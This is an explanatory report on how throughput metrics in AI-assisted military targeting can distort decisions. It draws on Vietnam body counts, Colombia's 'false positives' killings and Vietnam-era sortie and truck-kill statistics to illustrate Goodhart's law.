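# Throughput metrics and optimization pressure in military decision-support systems

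## What do military decision-support systems do, and what is counted?

A military decision-support system is software that gathers and analyses data and recommends options, while a person formally decides. Armed forces use such systems for supply, maintenance and wargaming, but the stakes are highest in targeting, which is choosing what to attack and by what means. There the software helps staff find possible targets, rank them and prepare them for a commander's approval. Military leaders often judge this work by a throughput metric, a count of output per unit of time, such as targets approved per day, sorties (flights by one aircraft) flown, or minutes from detection to strike. Each of these is a proxy, measured in place of the goal because the goal, usually some change in what the enemy can do or is willing to do, is hard to measure.

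Computers have done some of this work for decades. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. A programmer wrote the rule, and the same inputs always give the same answer. Newer systems use machine learning to find statistical patterns in large stores of imagery, communications and location data, and it is often hard to trace how a given input led to a given output. The best known include Israel's Gospel and Lavender and the American Maven Smart System. Every US regional command uses Maven, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

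A military decision-support system can produce a description (these vehicles are fuel trucks), a forecast (they will be at the bridge tomorrow) or a recommendation (attack them there). Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, point out that one system may do any or all of these. Nadibaidze and colleagues use the word "support" because it is the common term, but they don't assume that the software helps, since in some reported cases it seems to have reduced the human role in the decision.

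### Advice and autonomy

Decision-support systems differ, at least in principle, from autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. The user "does not choose, or even know, the specific target(s)" (ICRC, 2021). Some writers count the landmine as a simple case. A decision-support system cannot attack a target itself, so if it labels a farmer's truck as a rocket launcher, nobody dies unless a person believes the label and acts on it.

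That makes the harm indirect, but not necessarily unlikely. An officer who approves each recommendation after a few seconds' glance still formally makes the decision, but automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, can nearly erase the distinction. Hardware blurs it too. Blanchard and Bruun cite the American Patriot air-defence missile, which has a manual mode, in which the operator fires, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages the selected target independently, so the same battery can fall into either category depending on a setting. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the Pentagon still has no agreed meaning for "autonomous weapons".

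### One target through six phases

US forces organise targeting as a cycle of six phases, set out in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018). NATO's cycle is much the same. Staffs often run several phases at once and return to earlier ones. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of the doctrine that allows more use of AI in designating targets, according to *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), which cites internal documents seen by Bloomberg. This report uses the 2018 phases and list names.

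Take an invented target, a fuel depot on the edge of a town that supplies an enemy armoured brigade.

The cycle begins with the commander's objectives, such as keeping the brigade from reaching a certain river for ten days. At this point the staff should also settle how it will recognise success, because later assessment depends on it. Software contributes little at this stage, and there is almost nothing to count. Blanchard and Bruun judge that using AI to shape objectives is still more aspiration than practice, though wargames may influence them indirectly.

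In target development, the second phase, analysts start from the whole fuel supply (refinery, pipeline, depots, tanker trucks) and work out how much this depot matters to it. They ask how much fuel the brigade already holds, how long a disruption would take to affect the front, and how fast the enemy could repair the damage. The answers can rule out the strike. If the brigade's own trucks carry two weeks' fuel, even an accurate strike that destroys the depot does nothing for a ten-day objective.

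If the depot passes that analysis, it gets an electronic folder and a place on the candidate list. A board then validates it by checking it against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may use force). It then joins the joint target list, or a restricted list if conditions apply. Finally, the air, land or naval commander puts it forward for attack in a given period. US intelligence agencies may also vet a doubtful candidate, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every target, because that would strain the agencies and take attention away from high-risk cases. The capacity to check targets is therefore limited even before anyone speeds up the supply of candidates.

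Software can speed up that supply in this phase. For the depot, it might flag unusual tanker traffic in satellite images. For people, Blanchard and Bruun describe systems that generate lists by inference, marking someone as a possible target because their pattern of life correlates with that of existing suspects. This creates more things to count: names proposed, folders completed, entries validated, and hours per folder.

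In the third step, capabilities analysis, specialists work out what kind of weapon would put the depot out of action, and how many, and estimate the harm to people and buildings nearby. They have long used mathematical models of weapon effects for part of this work, with inputs such as the target's size and hardness and the angle at which a bomb falls. More recently, one US company has advertised a chatbot to help choose the munition. The numbers at this step are predictions, such as a probability of damage or an expected count of civilian casualties. The Joint Chiefs say that the decision to strike, or to pass the case to higher authority, must not rest "solely" on "a mechanistic or numeric process".

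In the fourth phase, the commander decides. The staff presents a draft list of targets in order of priority, often more than the available aircraft and missiles can strike, and draws a cut line where it expects resources to run out. The commander approves, rejects or changes the list, and planners assign forces. The natural measure of this phase is the number of targets approved. Software can match aircraft to targets and may soon do more of the ranking. An official told reporters how staff might feed a list of possible targets into a generative AI system and ask it which to strike first, with humans vetting the answer, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Pentagon nears use of untested AI in life-and-death war targeting decisions* (2026). Adding targets to the list does not increase the number of strikes until the force can strike more than the list holds. The list then becomes the bottleneck,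 and the pressure moves to the people who fill it.

Execution is the fifth phase. Crews plan the mission, and the staff checks that the depot is at the location listed in its target folder and that striking it still contributes to the objective. For targets that move or turn up unexpectedly, such as a tanker convoy, the staff runs a compressed sequence of find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Software can hold a track on the convoy or alert an operator when it stops. This phase produces more numbers than any other, with sorties, bombs released, targets struck and minutes from detection to strike all recorded as a by-product of the work.

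Combat assessment comes last. Its core is battle damage assessment, a staged review of what the strike hit, how badly, and to what effect. The first report, usually from a single source, is due one to two hours after the information arrives and covers little more than whether the strike hit. The second, due after four to six hours, gives an estimate of whether the depot can still pump fuel. The third, issued daily, covers the whole fuel system. Software can compare images from before and after the strike. When no information exists, analysts usually leave the entry blank or mark it "unknown", though they may instead enter a prediction based on how such weapons normally perform. The Joint Chiefs concede that these estimates become less reliable the further they go beyond the immediate damage. Establishing whether the brigade has slowed down may take days, weeks or months, so the answer may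 come after the objective's ten-day limit.

### The legal duties

Validation includes a legal check, in which three duties matter most. Their main written source is the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel have not ratified it, but both recognise distinction and proportionality as binding on them.

The principle of distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objectives. The principle of precautions in attack requires them to take constant care to spare civilians. They must do what is feasible to verify the target, and choose means and timing that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. The principle of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates.

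The staff has to establish that the depot serves the brigade, check whether a smaller bomb or a strike at three in the morning would spare the neighbouring street, and then judge whether the deaths it still expects would be excessive relative to the advantage of delaying the brigade at the river. No formula settles that last judgement, which also depends on the fuel analysis from the second phase. If the brigade already has two weeks' fuel, the anticipated advantage is close to zero, and even modest harm may be excessive. Poor target development therefore creates legal problems as well as wasting bombs.

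The ICRC notes that these rules apply to AI as they do to any other means of warfare. They do not reserve particular steps for humans. US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions", and CNN reported that the law makes commanders responsible for those decisions but sets no explicit limit on where in the process AI may be used. All three duties apply to each attack, so a daily total of strikes does not show whether each strike met them.

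### The target bank and three different counts

A target bank is a stored list of places or people that a staff has vetted as targets for possible later strikes. US doctrine has no exact equivalent, but the closest are the databases that regional commands keep for their war plans and the joint target list drawn from them. Strikes deplete the bank. A force that starts with 900 targets, adds ten a day and strikes a hundred a day will empty its bank in ten days unless it slows down or finds a quicker way to add targets.

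Public statements about targeting often conflate three numbers: targets nominated, which an analyst or a program has proposed; targets approved, which a person has cleared; and targets struck, which forces have attacked. If a headquarters nominates 200 targets, approves 90 and strikes 40 in one day, a spokesperson could truthfully report any of the three as the day's "targets". The figures also don't give an approval rate, since some of the 90 may have been nominated a week earlier, and some of the 40 may have come from a bank built up before the war. Even a properly calculated rate would be ambiguous, because officers may approve nearly everything either because the proposals are excellent or because the review is lax.

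The official vocabulary makes the counts more ambiguous. In American doctrine, a "nomination" happens once when somebody first suggests the depot for study and again, after validation, when a commander puts it forward for attack. "Approval" could likewise mean the validation board's decision or the commander's signature on the final list. A target also has no fixed size. The depot might be one target with thirteen aimpoints, or a pump house and twelve tanks, each with its own entry. The United States entered a formal reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine because the alliance defines "target" more broadly than Washington does, so adding two allies' totals from the same campaign may not produce a meaningful figure.

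### Performance, effectiveness and the pull of output

Military planners distinguish measures of performance from measures of effectiveness. A measure of performance shows whether forces did a task. For the depot, it could be the number of bombs that landed on the pump house. A measure of effectiveness shows whether doing the task brought the intended result nearer. In the same example, it could be the distance the brigade covers each day. The Joint Chiefs describe a mission that hits the designated target at the designated time but does not achieve the objective, because nobody had properly linked the target to it.

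Measuring performance is useful. A commander who does not know whether the bombs hit the pump house cannot learn anything from the brigade's movements afterwards. Speed can also matter in its own right, because a mobile missile launcher may move before a slow staff approves an attack on it. Jesse Crifasi, a retired US Army targeting officer writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, lists among the lessons of recent research that time is "the most compelling performance metric" for AI in targeting. That is defensible as a claim about performance, but the time taken to reach a target does not show whether it was worth reaching quickly.

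Data on output are much easier to get than data on effect. They are quick to collect, because they are already in the orders and mission reports that a staff writes anyway. They allow, or seem to allow, comparison between units and between wars. They are also available long before anyone knows whether the war is going well. In March 2026, about a week into the American strikes on Iran, US forces had hit more than 2,000 targets, 1,000 of them in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, put the effort at nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, though the scale of that assault revealed little about the years that followed. No comparable figure could yet have existed for what the strikes on Iran had achieved.

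A count does little harm until promotion, praise or resources depend on it. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a measure to lose its value as a measure once people or machines are rewarded for raising it. If headquarters ranks its targeting teams by targets struck per week, a team can climb the ranking by finding more depots that the brigade depends on, which is slow. It can also enter the twelve tanks as separate targets, prefer easy targets to important ones, or spend twenty minutes on a folder that used to take a day. The weekly figure rises in every case, so headquarters can no longer tell from it how the team raised its count. The Joint Chiefs warned staffs of a similar problem, "simply servicing a list of targets".

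## What happened when armies rewarded body counts?

During the Vietnam War, US commanders used the number of enemy dead to judge both the progress of the war and the performance of their officers. They did so partly because they could no longer measure progress by the territory they captured. In Normandy in 1944, Allied generals could track their advance on a map, and even when it stalled they could count the hedgerows their troops had taken. South Vietnam had no front line, and after American troops cleared a valley and left, the Viet Cong, the southern communist insurgents, could return.

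The strategy also required a count of enemy dead. At a conference in Honolulu in February 1966, the US secretaries of defense and state gave General William Westmoreland, who led the Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), goals that included wearing down enemy forces as fast as they could field new men. Officials called the point at which losses overtook replacements the crossover point. Westmoreland's intelligence chief said that "to obtain the attrition rate, enemy bodies had to be counted," as Daddis recounts in *No Sure Victory* (2009), a study of the army's metrics by an army officer.

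An enemy force shrinks only if its losses exceed the men it recruits or sends in. A body count includes most of the losses but doesn't measure the replacements. American agencies never settled the other figures, and in 1969 the CIA and MACV still disagreed about how many Viet Cong there were. The enemy could also largely control its own losses. One army report found that the enemy had started 88 percent of the fighting against US forces, so it could often lose fewer men by fighting less. Even an honest count could not have shown that the crossover point, when losses would exceed replacements, was near. In March 1966 MACV's staff reported a 17 percent rise in Viet Cong killed, and admitted in the same document that the enemy's strength was "largely undiminished".

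### From the battlefield to Saigon

MACV required an actual count of bodies for a confirmed kill. The count could include males of fighting age and anyone else, male or female, "known to have carried arms". On its natural reading, this rule did not require any evidence that a dead man of fighting age had been armed. Units were not supposed to report probable kills, and counts from the air had to meet the same standard as counts on the ground.

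Units broke even this loose rule or could not follow it. Soldiers rarely marked corpses, so two patrols could count the same one. After a battle at Lo Khe in March 1966, the 1st Infantry Division celebrated 199 enemy dead and estimated another 300 from air observation. Pressure for a number could also lead officials to announce one before soldiers had finished counting. When the siege of a Special Forces camp at Pleiku lifted in late 1965, MACV's chief of staff wanted a body count for a briefing. The camp's commander, Major Charles Beckwith, replied that his men had not yet been outside the wire. By the time he reported forty enemy casualties, officials in Saigon had announced about five times as many.

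The Pentagon's own Systems Analysis office noted that there were "no penalties for overstating enemy losses", while a low body count could lead to sharp questions about why so many Americans had died for so little.

High body counts brought rewards. Daddis quotes a staff officer who believed that all tactical commanders were judged on how many enemy they killed, how many operations they launched and how successful they were. In October 1966 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara visited one division and complained that its body count was lower than another's. A brigade commander in the 101st Airborne congratulated a subordinate on a battle by citing eight American dead against 97 North Vietnamese.

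The 25th Infantry Division turned the practice into a contest called "Best of the Pack". A platoon earned ten points for each "possible body count", a hundred for each captured crew-served weapon, such as a heavy machine gun, and two hundred for each tactical radio. It lost five hundred points for each American killed. The scheme made some sense because it penalised recklessness and gave the most credit for captured equipment, which is hard to fake. But a platoon could offset the death of one of its own men with fifty possible enemy dead, and "possible" was a lower standard than MACV's.

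### Three different failures

Rewarding body counts can lead units to report deaths that did not happen, neglect useful work that earns no credit, and kill people in order to count them. These failures need different remedies. Requiring an inspector to see every body may stop false reports, but it will not detect a unit that kills real guerrillas and neglects everything else. If soldiers are willing to murder for the count, the requirement may make matters worse, because a murdered civilian's body would satisfy it. The inspector would also have to find out who each dead person was.

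Whereas Pleiku is a case of false reporting, Operation Masher, in early 1966, comes closer to misdirected effort. By its own count, the 1st Cavalry Division killed 1,342 enemy fighters in 41 days, and one of its brigades reported forty enemy dead for each American killed. The fighting destroyed fifteen hamlets. The American general in charge of the region told a reporter that neither the US nor the South Vietnamese command could spare troops for pacification, the slower work of establishing government control and winning villagers' support. The Viet Cong returned after the division left.

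It is hard to say how much of this the body count caused. Westmoreland believed that troops had to defeat the enemy's large units before pacification could succeed, so commanders might have fought much the same operation without a count. But the rewards did favour fighting large units over pacification. Daddis observes that a battalion commander who spent a year pacifying a district could not hope for the attention that a few days of heavy fighting brought.

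### Operation Speedy Express

In December 1968 the 9th Infantry Division, under Major General Julian Ewell, began Operation Speedy Express in the northern Mekong Delta, a heavily populated farming region. According to the Vietnam War Commemoration's *Operation SPEEDY EXPRESS Begins*, by the end of May 1969 MACV had reported nearly 11,000 enemy casualties and almost 750 captured weapons, and about 270 Americans had died. Wikipedia's *Operation Speedy Express* gives 10,889 claimed dead and 748 weapons (688 individual and 60 crew-served). *operation SPEEDY EXPRESS information*, from the helicopter pilots' association VHPA, gives 10,899 dead, and the difference looks like a copying error. Either total gives about 14.5 claimed dead for each captured weapon.

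The ratio of enemy to American dead also rose, from 24 to 1 in the operation's first month to 68 to 1 in March and 134 to 1 in April, according to a history excerpted on Bookmate. By then the 9th accounted for a third of the enemy dead reported by the eight US divisions the Pentagon was tracking.

The shortage of weapons suggests that something was wrong with the count, but it does not show what. The division may have invented some of the deaths, or the deaths may have been real and many of the dead may have been civilians. The shortage could also have innocent explanations. Survivors could have carried rifles away or dropped them in canals, helicopter crews firing at night could not easily land to search, and some members of the Viet Cong were porters or political organisers who carried no gun. The kill ratio is just as ambiguous, because it could have risen if the division got better at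 ambushes or if more of the people it shot were unable to shoot back.

Comparing the 9th with other divisions in Vietnam helps a little, because they all had to deal with darkness and enemies who carried off weapons. David Hackworth, who commanded a battalion during the operation, said that the 9th had the lowest ratio of captured weapons to enemy killed of any division in the country. The comparison is imperfect because the delta is wetter and more crowded than most of the country, but a gap this large is hard to attribute to the canals. According to the online encyclopedia Knowledge (XXG), Hackworth blamed the slaughter of "a lot of innocent Vietnamese civilians" on the drive by Ewell and his chief of staff, Ira Hunt, for the highest count.

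In 1972 the Army's inspector general also found that "a fairly solid case can be constructed" for several thousand civilian casualties, as quoted in HistoryNet's *Praising 'Unparalled' Pioneers of Tactical Innovation*. Wikipedia gives a range of 5,000 to 7,000, citing an internal Defense Department report that may be the same document. If all of those people died and were included in the body count, civilians made up between 46 and 64 percent of it. Excluding them leaves between five and eight dead for each captured weapon, so civilian deaths on that scale would explain much of the gap between bodies and weapons, but perhaps not all of it.

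These figures don't show why soldiers fired. Some may have killed civilians to raise the count. Others may have followed rules that let them shoot anyone in a "free fire zone", or anyone who ran or was out after dark, and then reported the dead as Viet Cong because the counting rule allowed it. In the second case, the count removed a reason to be careful, since a mistaken shooting was recorded as a success, but it did not directly cause the killing.

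### The commanders' defence

Ewell and Hunt give their own account of the division's methods in *Sharpening the Combat Edge* (Ewell and Hunt, 1974), which the Army published. Ewell had come across operations research, the use of mathematics to improve how organisations run, in an earlier post, and Hunt had worked in the Pentagon's office for management planning. They describe their approach as a blend of military judgment, data collection and simple problem-solving, and apply it to personnel, helicopters, intelligence, tactics and pacification. They write that the analytic approach "seemed to help produce sizable increases in both overall performance and efficiency".

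Measuring results and keeping the changes that improve them is a reasonable way to run many parts of an army. If a division wants more helicopters ready to fly each morning, it can change its maintenance schedule, count the ready helicopters and keep whichever schedule works better. The count closely matches what the division wants, and a mechanic cannot easily fake a working helicopter.

Trying out tactics and keeping those that produce more enemy dead is riskier. This method favours a better ambush, a looser definition of who is an enemy and an inflated report alike, because each raises the body count. Anyone who uses only the body count to judge results cannot tell them apart. Ewell and Hunt acknowledge that in many cases they could not determine why operations had gone so well, and that they had lost some of the data and relied on memory. They also devote a whole chapter to the limitations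 of analysis. But they treat the improvement itself as settled, although the weapons figures cast doubt on it.

Daddis notes that Ewell defended body counts in the book. Decades later, Hunt returned to the subject in a history of the division. Reviewers disagree about whether that history deals with the missing weapons. HistoryNet credits Hunt with addressing the problem directly, while SpeedReaders' *The 9th Infantry Division in Vietnam* complains that "Hunt offers no answer". The Army did not treat Speedy Express as a failure at the time, and Ewell went on to command II Field Force, a much larger formation around Saigon.

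### Too many numbers

The US Army measured more than body counts in Vietnam, and Daddis wrote the study largely to correct the view that it counted nothing else. MACV's monthly "Measurement of Progress" reports also covered force ratios, air sorties, lost weapons, road security and the defence of hamlets, which a computerised survey scored as well. Daddis argues that the army "went about measuring everything and, in a real sense, measured nothing", mainly because few officers knew how to judge progress against an insurgency and the command never agreed on which goal came first.

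A body count made some sense when American troops fought North Vietnamese regiments in the Central Highlands, where both sides had come to destroy each other's units. It was little help in judging whether a village in the Mekong Delta was slipping out of the Viet Cong's control. Without an agreed strategy, nobody could say how much weight each measure should have in each place. In July 1968, a memorandum for Westmoreland's successor, General Creighton Abrams, presented statistics but stated that there was "no significant relationship among the data" and that no firm conclusions followed. Abrams thought population security was a better measure than body counts but never revised the reporting system. In August 1969, MACV received a new mission that no longer included defeating the enemy, but it did not change its progress briefings.

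The officers who might have improved the measures had little reason to try. They served one-year tours, MACV could expect only five or six months of work from a staff officer, and promotion depended on commanding troops.

Daddis's account complicates the claim that Vietnam illustrates Goodhart's law but does not refute it. The law concerns the measures people are rewarded for raising, which may be only some of those an organisation collects. MACV's staff reported dozens of indicators, yet Daddis also finds that by 1966 field commanders were judging themselves by enemy dead. Having so many other figures probably made this easier, because headquarters never told officers which ones to prioritise and everyone could see which one brought praise. Many senior officers knew the measure was poor. In a 1974 survey of army generals who had served in Vietnam, 55 percent called the kill ratio a "misleading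 device to estimate progress".

### Colombia's false positives

The evidence that soldiers killed to raise the body count is much clearer in Colombia than in Vietnam, where it is often impossible to tell such killings from careless ones. Between 2002 and 2008, soldiers across Colombia lured or abducted civilians, killed them, put weapons on the bodies and reported them as guerrillas killed in combat. Colombians call these cases "false positives". In 2021 the Special Jurisdiction for Peace, the transitional court created by Colombia's 2016 peace agreement, announced that at least 6,402 people had been killed this way during that period.

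The killings rose sharply after Álvaro Uribe became president in August 2002 and stepped up the war against left-wing guerrillas. Soldiers who reported kills could receive medals, promotions and leave. One said a killing earned fifteen days off, and units tried to "earn" time off as important holidays approached. (A US soldier in Vietnam similarly recalled getting three days at the beach for a confirmed kill.) From November 2005, a secret order, Directive 29, also provided official payments. Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues (2020) identify several weaknesses in the order in *The Perils of High-Powered Incentives*. The payments were meant for civilian informants, but the order did not clearly exclude soldiers, and some collected them. It set no limit on the total paid for low-ranking guerrillas. Units did not need a superior's permission before an operation, and they could use intelligence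 produced afterwards to justify a death.

Directive 29 paid for captured weapons as well as bodies. In the Mekong Delta, the weapons count had exposed a problem with the body count because nobody had made the two match. Colombian soldiers made their counts match by planting guns they had bought illegally or kept, unregistered, from earlier operations. Some staged the scenes badly, and investigators found one corpse with its boots on the wrong feet and another whose gun had never been fired. A second measure is a useful check on the first, but it loses much of its value once the people being checked know about it and can supply what it counts.

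Rewards also encouraged rivalry between commanders. Colonel Borja, who led a special unit in the army's 11th Brigade, confessed to 57 false positives. He said a superior, another colonel, set targets for kills and wanted the brigade to top the national ranking. When a general took over the brigade and began to investigate, its reported kills fell from 181 to 60 a year.

### How the rewards worked

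Acemoglu and colleagues use a standard economic model of someone with two tasks. An officer can put effort into killing guerrillas, $a_T$, or into killing civilians and passing them off as guerrillas, $a_F$. Headquarters sees only a combined score, in which the false kills carry a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Where local courts and prosecutors are good at exposing fakes, $\alpha$ is close to 0. Suppose, for simplicity, that no civilians die by accident and that neither kind of effort makes the other harder. The officer's best choices are then

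$$a_T = \frac{\pi s}{c_T}, \qquad a_F = \frac{\alpha \pi s}{c_F}$$

Here $s$ is the strength of the rewards, $\pi$ is how much the officer's career depends on reported results, and $c_T$ and $c_F$ set how quickly the burden of each kind of effort grows. Doubling the rewards doubles both kinds of effort. If the courts improve until $\alpha$ reaches zero, the murders stop and the effort against real guerrillas stays the same.

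Weak courts pushed up civilian deaths while leaving guerrilla deaths unchanged, a pattern that deliberate killing would produce. The full model also allows for accidental deaths, because a defender of the army could argue that harder fighting always kills more civilians. But harder fighting alone should not have produced this pattern.

The economists tested this on 893 municipalities from 2000 to 2010, treating 2003 to 2008 as the years of strong rewards. Their records of killings came from a Jesuit research centre that draws on the press and on clergy in remote areas. They measured the weakness of local courts by the share of complaints against local officials that concerned the judiciary in the late 1990s. They also recorded how many of the brigades in each place were commanded by colonels. The army was expanding so fast that it gave colonels posts once reserved for generals. Colonels had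 more to gain from good statistics than generals did, because promotion to general is the hardest step in a Colombian officer's career.

| Average deaths per municipality per year | 2000–2002 | 2003–2008 | 2009–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians presented as guerrillas | 0.022 | 0.207 | 0.008 |
| Actual guerrillas and paramilitaries killed by government forces | 1.267 | 0.868 | 0.185 |

False positives rose more than ninefold while real combat deaths fell by almost a third. The guerrillas had retreated to remoter areas, so the fall does not prove that soldiers neglected them. Comparing places gives better evidence. During the reward years, false positives rose more where courts were weak and where colonels held more of the commands. Deaths of real fighters also rose more where colonels held more of the commands. They did not rise more where courts were weak, so the increase in false positives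 there fits deliberate killing better than accident.

These differences are fairly small. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that replacing every colonel with a general would have cut false positives by about 6.5 percent, and bringing every municipality's courts up to the level of the best would have cut them by about 10 percent. Either change would have altered the number of real fighters killed by about 2 percent or less. Better courts might therefore have saved lives with almost no loss of military effectiveness, but weak courts account for only a small part of the ninefold rise. The method compares places within the same year, so it cannot measure the rewards' nationwide effect, which may have been much larger.

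The paper states that its estimates are not causal. The researchers knew where each killing took place but not which brigade was responsible, and only 13 of the 158 commanders led a brigade both as a colonel and as a general, too few for a good comparison of the same person in both ranks. The data are also incomplete. The research centre recorded 1,513 victims between 1988 and 2011, less than a quarter of the court's figure for a much shorter period. Undercounting would distort the results if it was worse in some kinds of municipality than in others.

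Colonels' share of commands kept rising after 2008, to 44 percent, while false positives almost disappeared. This helps to rule out the rival explanation that colonels were simply less experienced or worse at controlling their troops. It is less clear what ended the false positives, because several things changed within a short time. In 2008 the press exposed the murder of 22 men from Soacha, on the edge of Bogotá, and the government then changed the reward rules, dismissed senior officers and set up a special unit of prosecutors.

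The rewards may also have weakened the courts. In the model, an officer who gains enough from false kills has a reason to weaken them. Consistent with this, the measure of judicial quality worsened during the reward years in municipalities where colonels held more of the commands. Acemoglu and colleagues also cite evidence that some officers corrupted or obstructed investigators. Attacks by guerrillas and paramilitaries did not fall in those municipalities.

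## What happened when air forces counted sorties and ran short of targets?

An air force can count its own flights far more reliably than an army can count enemy dead. Each sortie leaves fuel records, a flight plan and usually a crew to question, so it is hard to invent one. But the count shows only that an aircraft went out. To learn more, some air forces have counted what their crews reported hitting, and those counts had many of the same problems as body counts. Air forces can also run out of listed targets while their aircraft can still fly.

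### Sorties over North Vietnam

From 1965 to 1968 the United States bombed North Vietnam in a campaign called Rolling Thunder. From December 1965 the Navy attacked the coastal areas and the Air Force attacked the areas further inland, as Welsh describes. Both services counted sorties, and histories of the air war often describe a rivalry over who flew more. Some also report that when bombs ran short in 1966, aircraft flew with partial loads to keep up the number of sorties.

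Suppose a wing has 120 bombs for the day and each aircraft can carry six. It can fly twenty full sorties, or sixty with two bombs apiece. The second plan triples the sortie count without delivering more bombs, and it exposes three times as many flights to anti-aircraft fire. *The War against Trucks* (Nalty 2005), an official history of the later bombing of Laos, reports that the Air Force lost 541 aircraft in Rolling Thunder. It is hard to say how many of those losses, if any, came from sorties that raised the count without increasing the number of bombs delivered.

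The rivalry also does not explain why the campaign disappointed. McNamara had concluded by 1966 that it was failing. The foreword to *Gradual Failure* (Van Staaveren, 2002), another official history, describes an Air Force operating with "so many restraints and to so little effect". Political limits on what pilots could attack would have mattered however headquarters measured results.

### Counting trucks in Laos

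When President Lyndon Johnson halted the bombing of North Vietnam in November 1968, the main air effort moved to the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of jungle roads through southern Laos that supplied communist forces in South Vietnam. The Commando Hunt campaigns against the trail lasted until spring 1972. Their best-known statistic was the number of trucks destroyed or damaged.

The statistics came from two separate sources, sensors and aircrews. Fighters dropped acoustic and seismic sensors in strings beside known roads, and relay aircraft passed the signals to a computer centre in Thailand, where analysts inferred truck movements from them. Using intelligence estimates of about four tons per truck, the analysts then estimated how much cargo entered Laos and how much reached the far end. The sensors did not reliably record whether a bomb had hit anything, so the Air Force relied mainly on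 its crews for that. The crews were often looking for trucks at night, over forest and through haze.

The table gives the dry-season figures that Gilster compiled in *The Air War in Southeast Asia* (1993). He had been an operations analyst for the Seventh Air Force, which ran the campaign.

| Dry season | Fighter and attack sorties per day | Gunship sorties per day | Trucks reported destroyed or damaged | Estimated tons entering Laos | Estimated tons getting through |
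|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–69 | 399 | 2 | 6,000 | 45,000 | 8,500 |
| 1969–70 | 288 | 8 | 10,000 | 54,000 | 19,000 |
| 1970–71 | 263 | 11 | 20,000 | 61,000 | 7,000 |
| 1971–72 | 182 | 13 | 10,000 | 31,000 | 5,000 |

In the second season, truck claims rose by two-thirds, but the supplies getting through more than doubled. Anyone following only the truck claims would have thought the campaign was going better. In the third season, claims doubled although fighters flew less. Gunships, which were slow, heavily armed aircraft with night sensors, accounted for much of that rise. Crews of one type of gunship, the AC-130, received credit for 12,741 of the trucks claimed that season.

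The third season's total is difficult to believe. The Seventh Air Force first reported 20,926 trucks destroyed or damaged, then tightened its criteria and cut the total by about 1,500. Its own analysts thought only about 3,375 trucks were operating in southern Laos at any given time. The original figure would mean that American aircraft hit about six times that many trucks in under seven months.

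Claims could legitimately exceed the size of the fleet to some extent, because the North Vietnamese could bring in replacements and repair damaged trucks that another crew would later hit. Gilster notes that "destroyed or damaged" meant only that a weapon had hit the truck, and that on average about 60 percent of such trucks were out of action. Applying that share to the 1970–71 claims still leaves about 12,500 disabled trucks, nearly four times the fleet. North Vietnam had been acquiring fewer than 6,000 trucks a year from 1968 through 1970.

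The Air Force tried to check reported hits using videotapes that AC-130 crews made through their television and infrared sensors, but fires and explosions blinded the equipment, and interpreters could confirm no more than half the hits. The rest may have been real, but the crews of the campaign's most productive truck-killer could not document much of their score.

The results of other strikes were even harder to see. CHECO (2020), an online copy of a wartime Air Force report, describes Commando Bolt, a technique in which a computer used the sensors to predict when trucks would pass a chosen point and aircraft timed their bombs to match. Between October 1970 and April 1971, crews reported 2,586 such strikes on moving trucks, with 338 trucks destroyed and 1,460 secondary explosions and fires. Over a slightly different period, weather completely hid the results of nearly 40 percent of the strikes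 on trucks. Staff analysts considered the crews' reports conservative, but had no other measure. Major General Alton Slay, the Seventh Air Force's operations chief, later doubted that anyone could prove Commando Bolt had "killed a single truck".

The B-57G bomber shows how a generous scoring rule can make a weapon look good. Slay called the aircraft a "disaster", yet its crews reported more than 1,900 trucks destroyed or damaged in the 1970–71 season and listed fewer than 100 of them as merely damaged. Compared with Gilster's 60 percent, this suggests that crews were recording almost every hit as a kill, though CHECO found it "even more impressive".

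Officers who served in the campaign disagreed about the truck totals. Colonel William Fairbrother, who commanded a special operations wing, accepted them because a truck had to explode or burn before his crews claimed it. Lieutenant Colonel Vaughn Gallacher, who worked in a control centre, found them "highly suspect". Another commander complained that forward air controllers, the airmen who directed strikes and reported results, were telling their superiors "what they want to hear". That sounds like the pressure behind the body counts, but darkness, double counting and hopeful readings of fires could have inflated the truck count even if nobody lied or was rewarded for high numbers.

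Intelligence agencies doubted the claims but did not dismiss them. The CIA's *North Vietnam's Trucks and the War* says the Air Force claimed nearly 18,000 trucks destroyed and 7,000 damaged in 1971, and notes that Washington analysts had long thought pilots' reports were probably too high. An earlier CIA memorandum referred to the "inflation known to exist in pilot reporting" but still judged that truck losses, if they continued at the rate of one particularly heavy month, would seriously erode the fleet unless imports rose.

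Even an accurate truck count would not have shown how much cargo arrived. Nalty collects estimates that are almost impossible to reconcile. The Seventh Air Force first reported that under 12 percent of the cargo entering Laos in 1970–71 had got through. General William Momyer, a former commander of the Seventh, later put it at about a quarter. Thomas Thayer, who analysed the war for the Defense Secretary's office, thought that more than two-thirds of what started down the trail reached the battlefield. Major General George Keegan, the Seventh's intelligence chief in 1968 and 1969, thought bombing could hold back at most 10 to 15 percent of the enemy's supplies. These estimates cover different periods, but that alone does not explain such a wide gap.

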